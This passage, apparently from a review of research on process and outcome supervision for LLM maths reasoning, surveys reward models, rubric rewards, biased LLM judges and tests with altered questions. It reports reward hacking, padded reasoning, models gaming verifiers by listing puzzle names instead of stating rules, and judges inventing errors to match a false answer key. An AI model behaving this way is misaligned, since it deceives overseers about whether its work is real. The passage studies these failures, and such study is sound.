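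However, every score in these experiments is a percentage of correct final answers. Lightman and colleagues did not measure how many of the chosen solutions had valid reasoning, and they did not use the reward model to train the language model. Only 14% of the solutions with human labels ended in a correct answer, so the reward model saw few examples of bad reasoning that reached a correct answer. The study is strong evidence that step labels help find correct answers, but the evidence about reasoning errors comes from Uesato and colleagues' smaller and noisier study.

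### Labelling steps by what happens next

Human labels are expensive. Wang, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Math-Shepherd*, replaced them with an automatic method that needs only the correct final answer $a^*$. To label a step, a language model continues the solution from that point $N$ times, reaching the answers $a_1,\dots,a_N$. The *soft label* is the share of continuations that reach the correct answer,

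$$y^{\text{soft}}=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{j=1}^{N}\mathbb{1}[a_j=a^*],$$

and the *hard label* is 1 if any of them does and 0 otherwise. Wang and colleagues used eight continuations.

This measures whether a step leaves the model able to reach the answer, which is not the same as whether the step is true. Take an arithmetic sequence that starts at 18 and changes by $d$ each time. The first six terms have the same sum as the first seven, and the question asks for the 13th term. The seventh term must be zero, so $d=-3$ and the 13th term is −18. Now suppose a solution wrongly says that the first six terms add up to $108+30d$, when the correct sum is $108+15d$. Eight continuations from this step might go as follows:

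| Continuations | What the model does next | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | Notices that the seventh term must be zero and never uses the sum | −18 |
| 2 | Writes some vague algebra, then an answer it memorised in training | −18 |
| 2 | Sets the wrong sum equal to the correct sum of seven terms, $126+21d$, and gets $d=2$ | 42 |

The false step gets a soft label of 6/8, or 0.75, and a hard label of 1. These labels are high because the model can recover from the mistake or can produce the right answer regardless of the step. The labels still come from final answers, so they bring back the bias of outcome supervision.

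The continuations are invented, but the problem and the false step come from *Math-Shepherd*. Wang and colleagues present a solution containing the sum $108+30d$ as a correct solution that their reward model picked out. The reward model scored that step 0.85.

A correct step can also get a hard label of 0. If a problem is so hard that only 5% of the model's continuations from a correct step succeed, all eight continuations will fail 66% of the time ($0.95^8$). Adding continuations reduces this error but makes false steps more likely to get a label of 1. A false step from which the model reaches the correct answer 20% of the time gets a label of 1 in 59% of cases with four continuations and in 83% with eight. Wang and colleagues checked 160 steps from GSM8K by hand and found that the hard labels were 86% accurate with four continuations, but less accurate with more.

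Training with the *Math-Shepherd* reward still raised one small model's accuracy on GSM8K from 77.9% to 84.1%, compared with 81.8% for an outcome reward model. But a reward model that gives false steps high scores can do well on such a test, because the test scores only final answers.

Zhang, Zheng and colleagues (2025), in *The Lessons of Developing Process Reward Models in Mathematical Reasoning*, tested this concern by training reward models on labels from three sources. They measured how well each one chose among eight solutions, and separately how well it found the first wrong step in a solution or recognised that there was none:

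| Source of labels | Labelled solutions | Correct answers, best of 8 (%) | Score for finding errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Continuations | 860,000 | 65.9 | 40.1 |
| A language model as judge | 860,000 | 65.3 | 46.5 |
| People | 264,000 | 64.9 | 56.5 |

The two scores rank the three in opposite orders, with the labels from continuations first when only answers counted and last when the task was to find errors. The first score is a poor way to choose between them because its differences are small and a majority vote did better than all three, with 66.2%. In four public process reward models, the lowest step score fell on the last step, which usually states the answer, in more than 40% of solutions. Zhang and colleagues take this as a sign that these models had partly gone back to judging outcomes.

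To fix this, they kept only solutions for which the continuations and the judge agreed on the location of the first error. This removed about 60% of the data, yet the resulting reward model found errors about as well as one trained on all the judge's labels. Their released model, which was of similar size and trained on more data with the same filter, scored 73.5 for finding errors. However, most process reward models still missed the majority of flawed solutions with correct answers.

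### Miracle steps

Mang and colleagues' study of "miracle steps" looks for the flaws that outcome supervision leaves behind and then tries to remove them. Mang and colleagues trained a small model, Qwen3-4B, with a reward for correct answers only. Four annotators then examined its flawed solutions with correct answers, with help from an automatic search for recurring patterns, and sorted the flaws into six types:

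| Flaw | Example | Cases |
|---|---|---|
| Neglected precondition | Dividing by $x$ without checking that it isn't zero | 34 |
| Numerical coincidence | Cancelling the 6s in 16/64 | 22 |
| Overgeneralisation | Testing a rule for 1, 2 and 3 and declaring it true for all numbers | 21 |
| Miracle step | Confused working, then suddenly the correct value of $x$ | 21 |
| Unverified assumption | Assuming that a triangle is equilateral, which happens to be the right case | 18 |
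| Irrelevant error | Getting −5 instead of 5 when the question asks for the absolute value | 15 |

A *miracle step* is a jump to a correct result that the preceding work doesn't support. In one example, the task was to find all pairs of functions $f$ and $g$ that satisfy an equation for every positive whole number $n$. After trying two pairs that failed, the model gave the right pair, $f(n)=n$ and $g(n)=1$, without deriving it. It checked only the case $n=1$ and wrote that there were no other solutions.

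To find out where such answers come from, Mang and colleagues made the model give a final answer with no written reasoning and collected its 64 most likely answers to each problem. These included the correct answer for 33% to 73% of problems, depending on the test. The figure was 83% for problems with miracle steps and 63% for problems with other flaws. Apparently the model often had access to the answer without deriving it, and could jump to it when the derivation failed.

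Mang and colleagues think memorised answers are a likely cause. Answers to AIME problems are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so 64 different random guesses would include the right one only 6.4% of the time. Easy problems don't explain the result well either, since the model usually failed the competition problems even with written reasoning. But the test doesn't settle whether the model had memorised the answers. For a problem whose answer is 809, the model's candidates included 807, 808 and 810, which could reflect either an imprecise memory or an informed estimate. Mang and colleagues describe the link with memory as a correlation. A comparison with soundly solved problems would also help, because a model might know those answers in advance just as often and still derive them properly.

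### Rewarding solutions with a rubric

To discourage such flaws, Mang and colleagues replaced the reward for correct answers with a score for the whole solution. A stronger model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, wrote a *rubric* for each problem, a list of things that any sound solution has to establish. For the problem about functions, a rubric might require a proof that no other pair works. Gemini also scored sample solutions from 0 to 10 using the rubrics, and a small reward model learned to reproduce its scores. Mang and colleagues then trained the same base model on the same 9,000 or so problems with each reward:

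| | Reward for correct answers | Rubric reward |
|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 problems with a correct answer in 1,024 attempts (%) | 57.9 | 83.9 |
| AIME 2024 problems with a correct and sound solution in 1,024 attempts (%) | 26.7 | 62.6 |
| Miracle steps | 175 | 50 |
| Neglected preconditions | 232 | 113 |
| Unverified assumptions | 213 | 167 |
| Irrelevant errors | 67 | 118 |

The rubric reward improved both the answers and the reasoning, and miracle steps fell by 71%. Irrelevant errors became more common, probably because the solutions were longer and had more places for a harmless slip. The percentages of problems solved overstate the model's usual performance, because a problem counts as solved if one attempt in 1,024 succeeds. AIME also has only 30 problems a year, so each one changes the score by more than three percentage points.

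Gemini wrote the rubrics, supplied the scores that the reward model learned from, and decided which of the final solutions were sound, so its verdicts could have favoured the model trained with the rubric reward. Mang and colleagues compared these verdicts with those of human experts and found good agreement and no such bias, which answers much of this objection. A harder problem is that the rubric reward passed on knowledge from Gemini, a much stronger model, while the reward for correct answers did not. The improvement may therefore come partly from Gemini's help and not from rewarding the process. Mang and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot separate the two.

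The rubric reward is also imperfect. Among correct answers to which the reward model gave full marks, 17.6% still had flawed reasoning.

### When the model learns to please the judge

A reward model's mistakes matter more in training than in evaluation, because training makes whatever the reward model overrates more common. Developers call the result *reward hacking*, where the model being trained learns to score well without doing what they wanted. Rewarding reasoning for how it looks can therefore make it less informative. In an extreme case, *Reward Under Attack* (Tiwari, Tomar and colleagues, 2026) describes a model trained on step scores alone that scored above 0.9 while its accuracy stayed below 4%.

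Even accurate step scores can teach a model to pad its reasoning. In *Stop Rewarding Hallucinated Steps* (2026), the reward depended on whether the source text supported each sentence of the reasoning, and the model learned to write correct sentences that added nothing. The paper countered this by penalising sentences that closely resembled earlier ones.

Rubrics have similar problems. *Step-wise Rubric Rewards for LLM Reasoning* (2026) points out that a single score for a whole solution rewards its good and bad steps equally, and that a model can raise its score by visibly rechecking its work without improving the answer. It proposes separate rubric scores for the steps. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports that, in an experiment outside mathematics, judges with rubrics preferred the trained model, while judges without rubrics preferred the original. Using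 a stronger judge didn't solve the problem. The trained model had improved mainly on criteria for whether something is present, and the rubrics had left out other important faults. In Mang and colleagues' experiment, Gemini judged the final solutions without the rubrics for individual problems, but it used the same list of flaws that had guided the design of those rubrics, so both the reward and the evaluation could have missed a flaw that wasn't on the list.

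Yu and colleagues rewarded two other properties of the reasoning: how much the model's answer depends on it, and whether another model can work out the answer from the reasoning alone. Adding these rewards to the one for correct answers improved both properties without lowering accuracy. Training the model briefly on a small set of good solutions beforehand also helped. But reasoning can have both properties and still be wrong. For example, the argument that Jupiter is a gas giant because all planets are gas giants would score well on both if the model relied on it.

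### Why developers still reward answers

Despite this work, Yu and colleagues describe rewards for verifiably correct answers as a standard part of training language models. *DeepSeek-R1* is a detailed published example, and DeepSeek chose to reward answers after trying to reward steps. According to *Modeling Authentic Research Trajectories* (2026), which reconstructs the project's history, the original report on the model gave three reasons for abandoning process reward models: steps are hard to define in general reasoning, the correctness of an intermediate step is hard to judge, and a learned judge leads to reward hacking and needs retraining. DeepSeek had already argued in the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) that checking answers by fixed rules resists manipulation.

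DeepSeek's later experience supports the concern about hacking. For tasks without a checkable answer, such as writing, DeepSeek did use learned reward models, but only in the last 400 of the 1,700 steps in the final stage of training, because using them for longer risked reward hacking.

DeepSeek also suspected that human ways of reasoning might limit a model, and wanted it to be free to find better ones. A process reward model trained on human labels could mark an unfamiliar but sound method as wrong. DeepSeek did still constrain the reasoning somewhat. R1-Zero sometimes mixed English and Chinese in its reasoning, so DeepSeek added a reward for keeping to one language when training R1. This made the reasoning easier to read but slightly lowered performance.

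These are good reasons to expect that rewarding answers will produce capable models, but they are not evidence that the reasoning will be valid. When a rule only compares answers, a fluent argument can't raise the score, but a lucky guess scores as well as a derivation. Ren and colleagues suggest that models take shortcuts for this reason, since guessing and checking is always better than giving up if only the answer counts. They have not tested this with a training experiment.

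Uesato and colleagues sensibly proposed using outcome supervision for tasks where someone can evaluate the result reliably and completely, and process supervision for the rest. For example, outcome supervision suits a chip design whose speed and power use can be measured, while process supervision suits a lesson, because the student needs to learn the steps.

### Computer-checked proof

DeepSeek's objection to learned judges doesn't apply if a program can check the steps by fixed rules. *Program Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) distinguishes a process reward model, which predicts whether a step is correct, from a programmatic check, which establishes whether the step meets a stated condition. Programmatic checking goes furthest in formal proofs, which are written in a language such as Lean so that a computer can check every step.

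*Step-Wise Formal Verification for LLM-Based Mathematical Problem Solving* (2025) gives a tiny example, a proof that if $A$ is true, then $B$ implies $A$:

| Line | Statement | Justification |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | $A$ | Assumption |
| 2 | $B$ | Assumption |
| 3 | $A$ | Repeats line 1 |
| 4 | $B \rightarrow A$ | Follows from lines 2 and 3 |

Each line either is an assumption or follows from earlier lines by a fixed rule. The program can check each line without judgment, and fluent writing can't hide a gap. A miracle step would fail at once, because no rule would lead to it.

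A formal proof shows that the theorem follows, but not how the model found the proof. The model may have worked it out, remembered it, or tried thousands of candidates until the program accepted one. As with the six primes, the result is true however the model found it, but the method matters to someone who wants to use the proof as evidence of how the model reasons about questions that no program can check.

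The proof also does not show that an accompanying explanation in ordinary language is correct. *VeriLogic* (2026) describes a training method that separately rewards the final answer, a formal proof, and agreement between these two and the verdict in the written reasoning. These checks do not cover every step of the written reasoning, so a model could earn all the rewards with a sound proof and a muddled explanation. *LeanPRM* (2026) uses Lean to label proof steps, then trains a model on those labels to check proofs in ordinary language. Lean checks each step directly, which avoids the bias of labels based on continuations. But the trained model, like other learned judges, can make mistakes.

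Finally, the formal statement may not match what its author meant. Suppose a bank wants proof that its software never lets an account go below zero, and someone represents the balance in Lean as a natural number (0, 1, 2 and so on). Lean's natural numbers can't be negative, and subtraction stops at zero, so withdrawing 5 from a balance of 3 leaves 0. The proof is then trivial and every step is correct, but it doesn't show whether the real software allows overdrafts. Lean can't detect this mistake, so someone has to compare the formal statement with what the bank wanted to know.

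## Evidence from tests of the judges: whether a correct answer hides a flawed step

Models write most of their reasoning in ordinary language, which no program can check by fixed rules, so a person or another language model has to judge it. Researchers test these judges on solutions with known flaws. The most informative test cases are flawed solutions with correct answers, because checking the answer doesn't reveal the flaw.

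### Planted flaws

Sun, Yeo and colleagues (2026), in *An Enigma of Artificial Reason*, took sound solutions to school and competition maths problems and damaged them in four ways while keeping the answer. This produced 1,001 flawed solutions with correct answers. For example, suppose that half of a class of 24 students are reading, a third are playing board games, and the rest are doing homework. The number doing homework is 4, and the four kinds of damage would look like this:

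| Flaw | Damaged version |
|---|---|
| Missing premise | The question no longer gives the size of the class or the fractions, but the solution uses them anyway |
| Shuffled steps | The solution starts with 24 − 20 = 4 and only later works out where the 20 comes from |
| Missing step | The solution finds that 12 are reading and 8 are playing, then states that 4 are doing homework |
| Circular reasoning | The solution says the number must be 4 because only 4 completes the class |

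Two control sets contained sound solutions with correct answers and flawed solutions with wrong answers. Judges graded each solution from 0 to 3, and any grade below 3 counted as detecting a flaw. Nine reasoning models graded the solutions and also solved the original problems. In addition, 195 American adults each solved three problems and graded nine solutions:

| Task | People, correct (%) | Nine models, correct (%) |
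|---|---|---|
| Solving the problem | 80.8 | at least 94.7 |
| Grading sound solutions | 83.1 | 90.5 to 96.6 |
| Grading flawed solutions with wrong answers | 80.3 | 97.4 to 99.9 |
| Grading flawed solutions with correct answers | 74.5 | 25.2 to 83.4 |

The models did very well except when a flawed solution had a correct answer. In those cases, OpenAI's o1, the oldest of the nine models, detected only 25.2% of the flaws, GPT-5 detected 51.6%, and Claude Fable 5, the best, detected 83.4%. People did only slightly worse when the answer was correct than when it was wrong.

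Sun and colleagues conclude that people outperform most of the models, but people graded only school arithmetic, while the models' scores also cover competition problems, on which the models did worse. People also wrongly marked down 16.9% of the sound solutions, compared with at most 9.5% for any model. Recall minus the false alarm rate, a measure Peirce used, is 0.58 for people, at least 0.74 for Claude Fable 5 and at most 0.48 for GPT-5.

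### Answer confirmation bias

Sun and colleagues attribute much of the models' failure to *answer confirmation bias*, a judge's tendency to accept reasoning because it leads to an answer the judge thinks is correct. They first looked for it in the judges' own chains of thought, or in summaries where companies don't release the full text. Another model classified these texts, and its labels matched people's on about three-quarters of a sample of 100. Judges often solved the problem themselves, saw that the answers matched, and then overlooked or excused the flaw.

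In one problem, Henry cycles 60 miles, stopping after 20 miles and again 15 miles before the end. The damaged solution goes from 40 miles remaining after the first stop to 25 miles between the stops, omitting the subtraction of 15. DeepSeek-R1 detected the gap but treated the subtraction as work the student had done without writing it down, and gave full marks.

A judge's written reasoning may not show why it reached its verdict, so the team also examined activations in four models with public weights. A *probe* is a simple classifier trained to detect a property from a model's activations. For GPT-oss-20B, the team trained a probe to distinguish sound solutions that the model had passed from flawed solutions that it had rejected. The probe was right about 89% of the time on new examples of both kinds, but less than half the time on flawed solutions that the model had wrongly passed.

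Sun and colleagues take this as a sign that a correct answer can corrupt the model's internal representation of bad reasoning. A simpler explanation is that the probe may have learned to predict the model's verdict, because every solution the model passed in the probe's training examples was sound. Such a probe would be wrong about every flawed solution that the model passed.

Training a probe on all three groups avoids this problem. That probe was still close to chance on the solutions that had fooled GPT-oss-20B, but the results by type of flaw were very uneven:

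| Flaw | Model's verdict correct (%) | Probe correct (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Circular reasoning | 93.7 | 97.3 |
| Missing premise | 68.2 | 66.4 |
| Missing step | 41.1 | 56.9 |
| Shuffled steps | 22.8 | 84.0 |

When the steps were shuffled, the model usually passed the solution, even though its activations usually contained a sign of the shuffling. When premises were missing, the probe did no better than the model's verdict.

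More direct evidence comes from *activation patching*, which replaces activations from one run of a model with those from another. Sun and colleagues took flawed solutions that a model had judged correct, raised the final answer by one, and recorded the model's activations at the answer. They then ran the model on the original solution, but substituted these activations. Between 52% and 86% of the verdicts changed to "incorrect", depending on the model. Changing the answer in the text had a similar effect.

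The answer therefore influences the verdict. But even a judge that ignores the steps should reject a solution with a wrong answer. In one published example, the patched model rejected a circular solution on the grounds that a coefficient was 22 instead of 21. The experiment doesn't show that the model would find the planted flaw if the answer didn't influence its verdict.

Mancoridis and Hitzig (2026) found a similar weakness in *The Consistency Dilemma in LLMs*, where ten models wrote deliberately flawed explanations and then judged them. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, agreement between the models' verdicts and their instructions was 0.79 when the answer was also wrong, but only 0.58 when it was correct. Some of the disagreement may come from explanations that weren't actually flawed.

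Process reward models, which score individual steps, are also worse at detecting flawed solutions when the final answer is correct. The best of the three that Sun and colleagues tested, released by Zhang and colleagues, detected 93.8% of flawed solutions with wrong answers but 67.8% of flawed solutions with correct answers. One suggested cause is that these models often learn from labels based on whether a step can still lead to the correct answer, though Sun and colleagues did not test this.

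### Whether a missing or shuffled step is an error

Many of the models' failures involve flaws that a reasonable grader might accept. GPT-oss-20B detected an average of 81% of the missing premises and circular arguments, but only 32% of the missing and shuffled steps. Any reader can supply Henry's missing subtraction. In a shuffled solution, the statements are all true and together establish the answer. People were also close to chance at detecting missing steps.

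The instructions told judges to mark down "logical leaps" and included a shuffled solution with a grade of 1. One worked example also skipped a step, but the explanation of its grade mentioned only its invented premises, so each judge had to decide how big a gap counted as a leap.

Researchers differ on whether an omitted step counts as an error. In an example from *LogicGraph* (2026), a solution derives "controlled" from "operational" and "dispensers" without citing the rule that connects them. A formal checker rejected the step, but language models passed it, apparently because they supplied the rule themselves. Yeadon and colleagues don't count an omitted derivation as an error unless it leads to a false statement, so they would pass Henry's solution, which Sun and colleagues count as flawed.

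Even some of the circular solutions are open to dispute. In one, Jeff has 60 toy vehicles and twice as many cars as trucks. The solution contains many invented principles, along with the argument that there must be 20 trucks because 20 plus its double is 60. GPT 6 Astra gave this solution full marks, which Sun and colleagues count as a failure. But the solution does include the check that 20 + 40 = 60, which is enough to establish the answer to such a simple problem.

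GPT-5's score of 51.6% therefore partly measures how strict it is about presentation. Missing premises are harder to excuse, because the solution uses facts that the question doesn't contain. Three of the open models still passed 27% to 37% of these solutions. Answer confirmation bias is a weaker explanation here, since a judge that tried to solve the damaged question should have found that it has no definite answer.

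### Flaws that models made themselves

Planted flaws may also differ from the mistakes models actually make. Yeadon and colleagues avoided this problem by using 237 solutions to 79 physics questions, all written by three leading models. Of the 237, 154 had correct answers, and 24 of those contained a false step. The other 83 had wrong answers, and each contained at least one error.

Eight language models judged the solutions under several conditions. In the blind condition, a judge saw only the question and the solution. In two others, it also saw the reference answer, which the instructions called unverified in one condition and known to be correct in the other. In the latter, the instructions also warned that a solution can reach the correct answer and still contain a false step. In a fourth condition, a judge gave a blind verdict, then saw the known answer and could revise its verdict.

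The main score was *balanced accuracy*, the average of recall and the share of sound solutions that the judge passes. A judge that guesses scores 0.5.

| What the judge knows | Balanced accuracy | Recall on flawed solutions with correct answers | Share of all flawed solutions whose first false step the judge found |
|---|---|---|---|
| No reference answer | 0.637 | 0.521 | 0.261 |
| Unverified answer | 0.712 | 0.495 | 0.291 |
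| Known answer | 0.796 | 0.438 | 0.379 |
| Known answer, after a blind verdict | 0.783 | 0.490 | 0.418 |

The judges scored much better overall when they knew the answer, and their recall on solutions with wrong answers rose from 0.653 to 0.951. But on flawed solutions with correct answers, recall fell by 0.083, with a 95% interval from a fall of 0.196 to a rise of 0.030. There were only 24 such solutions, too few to show whether knowing the answer lowered recall, but the results give no sign that it helped.

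Ling, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Correct Prediction, Wrong Steps?*, also found little benefit from knowing the answer. They asked four models to find faulty steps in three classes of error, with and without the answer. Eleven of the twelve comparisons showed no significant difference, and the other showed a negligible gain.

If judges missed these 24 flaws, it would often do little harm, since only two of the flaws undermined the argument for the answer. The experiment is better evidence about whether judges read the steps than about how often they would accept a seriously wrong argument.

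### How the overall score hides the failure

The rise in balanced accuracy is easy to reconstruct. Of the 107 flawed solutions, 83 had wrong answers and 24 had correct ones, so overall recall is

$$r=\frac{83}{107}\,r_{\text{wrong}}+\frac{24}{107}\,r_{\text{correct}}.$$

Without the reference answer, this is 0.776 × 0.653 + 0.224 × 0.521 = 0.62. With it, the result is 0.776 × 0.951 + 0.224 × 0.438 = 0.84. The gain on wrong answers outweighs the loss on correct ones because it is larger and wrong answers have more than three times the weight. The share of sound solutions that the judges passed also rose, from 0.655 to 0.757. Averaging the two measures gives about 0.64 without the reference answer and 0.80 with it.

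A program that only compares the final answer with the answer key would do better still. It would flag all 83 wrong answers but none of the 24 flawed solutions with correct answers, so its recall would be 83/107, or 0.776. It would also pass every sound solution, giving it a balanced accuracy of (0.776 + 1)/2 = 0.888. This is higher than the judges' average in any condition, even though the program does not check the reasoning.

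On solutions with correct answers alone, the judges' balanced accuracy barely changed, from 0.586 without the reference answer to 0.597 with it, and both values are close to chance. Seeing the reference answer made judges more likely to pass any solution that matched it, so they accepted more of the sound solutions but, if anything, caught fewer of the flawed ones.

Larger tests can have the same weakness. For *PRIME* (Wang, Guo and colleagues, 2026), experts labelled 2,530 solutions to university-level problems, and judges had to decide whether both the answer and the derivation were right. Claude Opus 4.5, without extended reasoning, was 89.6% accurate when judging the answer alone and 78.9% accurate when judging the answer and derivation together. The main scores pool all the solutions, so they don't show how many flawed derivations with correct answers each judge caught.

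### Giving the judge a false answer

Yeadon and colleagues then changed only the reference answer. They took 82 solutions with wrong answers and told seven of the judges that each solution's wrong answer was known to be correct. The judges flagged 66 percentage points fewer of the solutions than they did with the true reference answer. They flagged 39 points fewer than with no reference answer, so the false reference made them miss errors they would otherwise have caught.

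In 177 cases, a judge without a reference answer correctly identified the first false step. The same judges passed only 2 of these solutions when given the true answer, but 98 when given the false one. Strong judges were affected too. Claude Fable 5 flagged 83% of the flawed solutions without a reference answer and 19% with a false one.

In the reverse experiment, the judges saw 50 sound solutions alongside a wrong answer presented as the known one. The share they flagged rose by 58 percentage points. In 83% of the newly flagged cases, they blamed a step in the middle of the solution, inventing an error in the reasoning to explain why its answer differed from the one they were given.

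It is reasonable for a judge to rely on a trusted answer. Every solution with a wrong answer in this set contained an error, compared with only 16% of those with a correct answer, so a match is real evidence that a solution is sound. But the judge's score then depends on the answer key as well as on its ability to check an argument. Answer keys also contain mistakes, and if a model gives the same wrong answer as the key, the judge faces the situation that this experiment created deliberately.

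A judge that can check the facts can still be misled by a false cue. In an example from *Grounded but Not Immune* (2026), a judge with access to a database confirmed that all 200 rows had been moved correctly. It still failed the work, scoring it 0.70 instead of 0.99, after reading an incorrect negative assessment attributed to an expert.

### Disagreement among experts

All these tests need a set of verdicts to treat as correct. In a pilot study, Yeadon and colleagues had six annotators label the same 18 physics solutions. Pairs of annotators agreed on whether the answer was correct 93% of the time and on whether the solution contained an error 86% of the time. They agreed on the first false step only 43% of the time, or 64% if neighbouring steps count as a match. Annotators disagreed mainly about how to treat ideas that were tried and then dropped within a solution.

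For the main study, the team compared labels from physicists with labels from a debate between two language models. The two sets of labels agreed on whether there was an error for 79% of solutions. Where both labels included the step containing the error, they agreed on the step 51% of the time. The lead author settled the disagreements without seeing which source each label came from, including those on 16 of the 24 flawed solutions with correct answers.

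Finding errors in mathematics is not much easier. In *ProcessBench*, Zheng, Zhang and colleagues (2024) had annotators with doctoral-level expertise look for the first error in each solution. They added annotators until three agreed, and discarded the roughly 30% of solutions for which five were not enough. Agreement was lowest on the hardest set. Even among the flawed solutions kept from that set, the first three annotators had all agreed on only 48%. Correct answers also hid errors most often there, in 52% of the solutions with correct answers, compared with 3.5% for school arithmetic.

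A judge that picks a different step from the labeled one may still have made a defensible choice, so scores for locating errors should be compared with how often experts agree on the step. Discarding disputed solutions gives cleaner labels but probably also makes the test easier than ordinary work.

Small labelling errors can also distort a judge's measured recall when flawed solutions are rare. If experts had wrongly labelled 5% of the 130 sound physics solutions as flawed, six or seven sound solutions would be counted with the 24 flawed ones. A perfect judge would rightly pass them, so its recall would appear to be only 79%.

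The experts may also share the judges' bias. Zheng and colleagues gave their annotators the reference solutions because the annotators hesitated without them. Yeadon and colleagues acknowledge that seeing the reference answer may have made their labellers miss subtle errors in solutions that reached it. Neither team measured how much this information affected the labels.

### Pupils who are right for the wrong reason

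Teachers also have to spot wrong reasoning behind pupils' correct answers. A pupil who works out (−8) − (−5) might write that 8 minus 5 is 3 and that the answer is −3 because there are negatives. That answer is correct, but the same rule gives −3 for (−5) − (−8), where the correct answer is 3. *Catching The Correct Answer Trap* (Imran and Bulathwela, 2026) studied 20,964 responses to 15 questions on a mathematics website, each with a short explanation from the pupil. Human raters had found a misconception behind a correct answer in 343 of the responses, or 1.6%.

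Two questions, (−8) − (−5) and solving $A/10=9/15$ for $A$, accounted for 71% of these cases. Both use numbers for which common wrong methods happen to give the right answer. The equation $2y=24$ produced almost none, because misunderstanding it rarely leads to 12. Question writers can avoid much of the problem by trying known wrong methods on their numbers and choosing new numbers if any of those methods gives the right answer.

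On 61 of the 343 cases, a small model trained on pupils' responses detected 57% of the misconceptions, and Gemini 3 Flash detected 84%. Imran and Bulathwela also tested Gemini on model-written solutions to competition problems, whose steps people had labelled. Gemini found errors in 93.5% of flawed solutions with wrong answers and 83% of those with correct answers. This gap is much smaller than most in Sun and colleagues' study, possibly because these errors were false steps rather than missing or reordered steps.

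In a follow-up, *The Correct Answer Trap* (2026), the same researchers let judges choose "needs clarification" when an explanation was too short to assess. They also compared detections with false alarms. Out of 1,000 typical responses, about 16 have a correct answer with a misconception and about 600 are sound. At the error rates they measured, three judges would do as follows:

| Judge | Misconceptions detected, out of 16 | Sound responses wrongly flagged, out of 600 |
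|---|---|---|
| BERT, a small model trained on these questions | 9 | 4 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 11 | 53 |
| Gemma 4 | 13 | 108 |

Gemma 4 has the highest recall but raises eight false alarms for each misconception it detects. Imran and Bulathwela conclude that automatic flagging can't work without a teacher at any foreseeable accuracy. Their figures for BERT are more encouraging, because about two-thirds of its flags would be right. But BERT misses seven of 16 misconceptions, and it was trained on responses to the same 15 questions, so it may do worse on new ones. The choice between these judges depends on whether missing a misconception is worse than having an unnecessary conversation with a pupil.

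### Choosing and testing a judge

A judge should give its verdict before it sees the reference answer, and evaluators should keep that verdict, so that the judge can't earn credit just for comparing answers. Yeadon and colleagues tested this procedure directly, but their 24 flawed solutions with correct answers are too few to show that it also improves detection. Revealing the answer afterwards gave the best results for locating the first false step, so evaluators can use a second verdict for that purpose.

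Hiding the reference answer doesn't remove all the bias, because the judge can still see the solution's own answer and may work out the correct one itself. Yeadon and colleagues also tried showing the judge the steps one at a time, without the ending. Balanced accuracy was slightly lower, at 0.614, but the judge could raise a false alarm at every step, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of hiding the conclusion.

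Evaluators should also separately report recall on flawed solutions with correct answers and the false alarm rate on sound ones. The answer-only program shows how badly a pooled score can mislead, which is enough to justify this without an experiment. A pooled score can still be useful for other purposes. Wang and colleagues found that a judge's accuracy on PRIME closely predicted how much a model improved when that judge supplied its rewards ($R^2>0.92$).

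An easy way to test a judge is to replace the reference answer with a false one and see whether the judge's verdict on the same solution changes. If it does, the verdict depended on the reference answer. Yeadon and colleagues tested seven judges this way, and all seven showed this effect.

More computation has helped judges in some cases but not in others. On PRIME, DeepSeek-V3.2's accuracy rose from 77% to 87% when it reasoned at length before its verdict. But a larger reasoning budget slightly lowered Gemini 3 Flash's balanced accuracy on pupils' work, from 87.6% to 86.2%. Majority voting isn't a safe remedy either. *Beyond the Answer Key* (2026) tested judges on solutions to linear equations and found that they often failed on valid but unusual methods, and that voting could amplify their consistent mistakes.

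Telling the judge which method to expect can reduce false alarms. When Imran and Bulathwela removed the description of the expected method from Gemma 4's instructions, its false alarm rate rose from 18.0% to 25.4%, but it detected as many misconceptions as before. They didn't test whether such a description makes a judge reject sound but unexpected methods.

When a pupil's explanation is unclear, the researchers propose asking another question that the suspected misconception would lead the pupil to get wrong. For example, a pupil who answered −3 to (−8) − (−5) could then be asked (−5) − (−8). The researchers generated such questions for seven cases, but no pupils have answered them yet.

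## Evidence from changed questions: whether the method survives when a shortcut fails

If two methods give the same answer to a question, a tester can't tell from the answer which one a model used. The tester can instead look for a question on which the methods disagree. For the pupil who cancels digits, 17/74 is such a question, because cancelling the 7s gives 1/4, which is wrong. Hakim and Masanam did something similar when they gave Pangu-Weather an area of low pressure with no wind. The tester can grade the answers without anyone reading the reasoning.

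The change has to suit the suspected shortcut:

| Change | Shortcut it can expose |
|---|---|
| Rename the objects but keep the logic | Listing the given cases instead of finding a rule |
| Alter a detail so that the familiar answer is wrong | Reciting a known solution |
| Remove the answer options | Working backwards from the options |
| Remove information that the solution needs | Guessing from the rest of the question |
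| Move to conditions where a standard method fails | Using a rule that holds only in the original conditions |

### Renaming the objects

Helff, Delfosse and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Gaming Verifiers*, gave models logic puzzles about toy trains. Each puzzle describes some trains and their cars and states which trains go east. The model has to find a rule that explains why those trains go east, such as "a train goes east if it has a red car". Some models just listed the eastbound trains by name instead. If a program checks only whether the output sorts the given trains correctly, it accepts both the list and the rule.

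*Isomorphic verification* checks the same output against a copy of the puzzle in which every train and car has a new name but the same properties. A rule about red cars still works, but a list fails because it contains none of the new names. Helff and colleagues count an output as a shortcut if it passes the original check and fails the renamed one. On the 250 hardest puzzles, the results included:

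| Model | Valid rules (%) | Shortcuts | Score if the checker accepts both (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 50 | 1 | 50 |
| GPT-5 mini, high reasoning effort | 44 | 59 | 68 |
| GPT-5 nano | 3 | 184 | 77 |
| OLMo-3.1 32B | 2 | 7 | 5 |
| OLMo-3 32B | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| GPT-4o | 1 | 0 | 1 |

With the lenient checker, GPT-5 nano would have ranked first even though it found almost no rules. Some lists from larger models in the same family were harder to recognise. GPT-5, for example, once wrote what looked like a general rule, but its conditions were the names of individual cars.

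Helff and colleagues conclude that these shortcuts are specific to models trained with rewards that a program can check. None of the models without such training used shortcuts, including GPT-4o, which solved few puzzles and so had many opportunities to use them. But OLMo-3 had such training and didn't use any either, and GPT-5 nano accounts for about three-quarters of all the shortcuts in the study. Helff and colleagues also had to presume how OpenAI trained its models.

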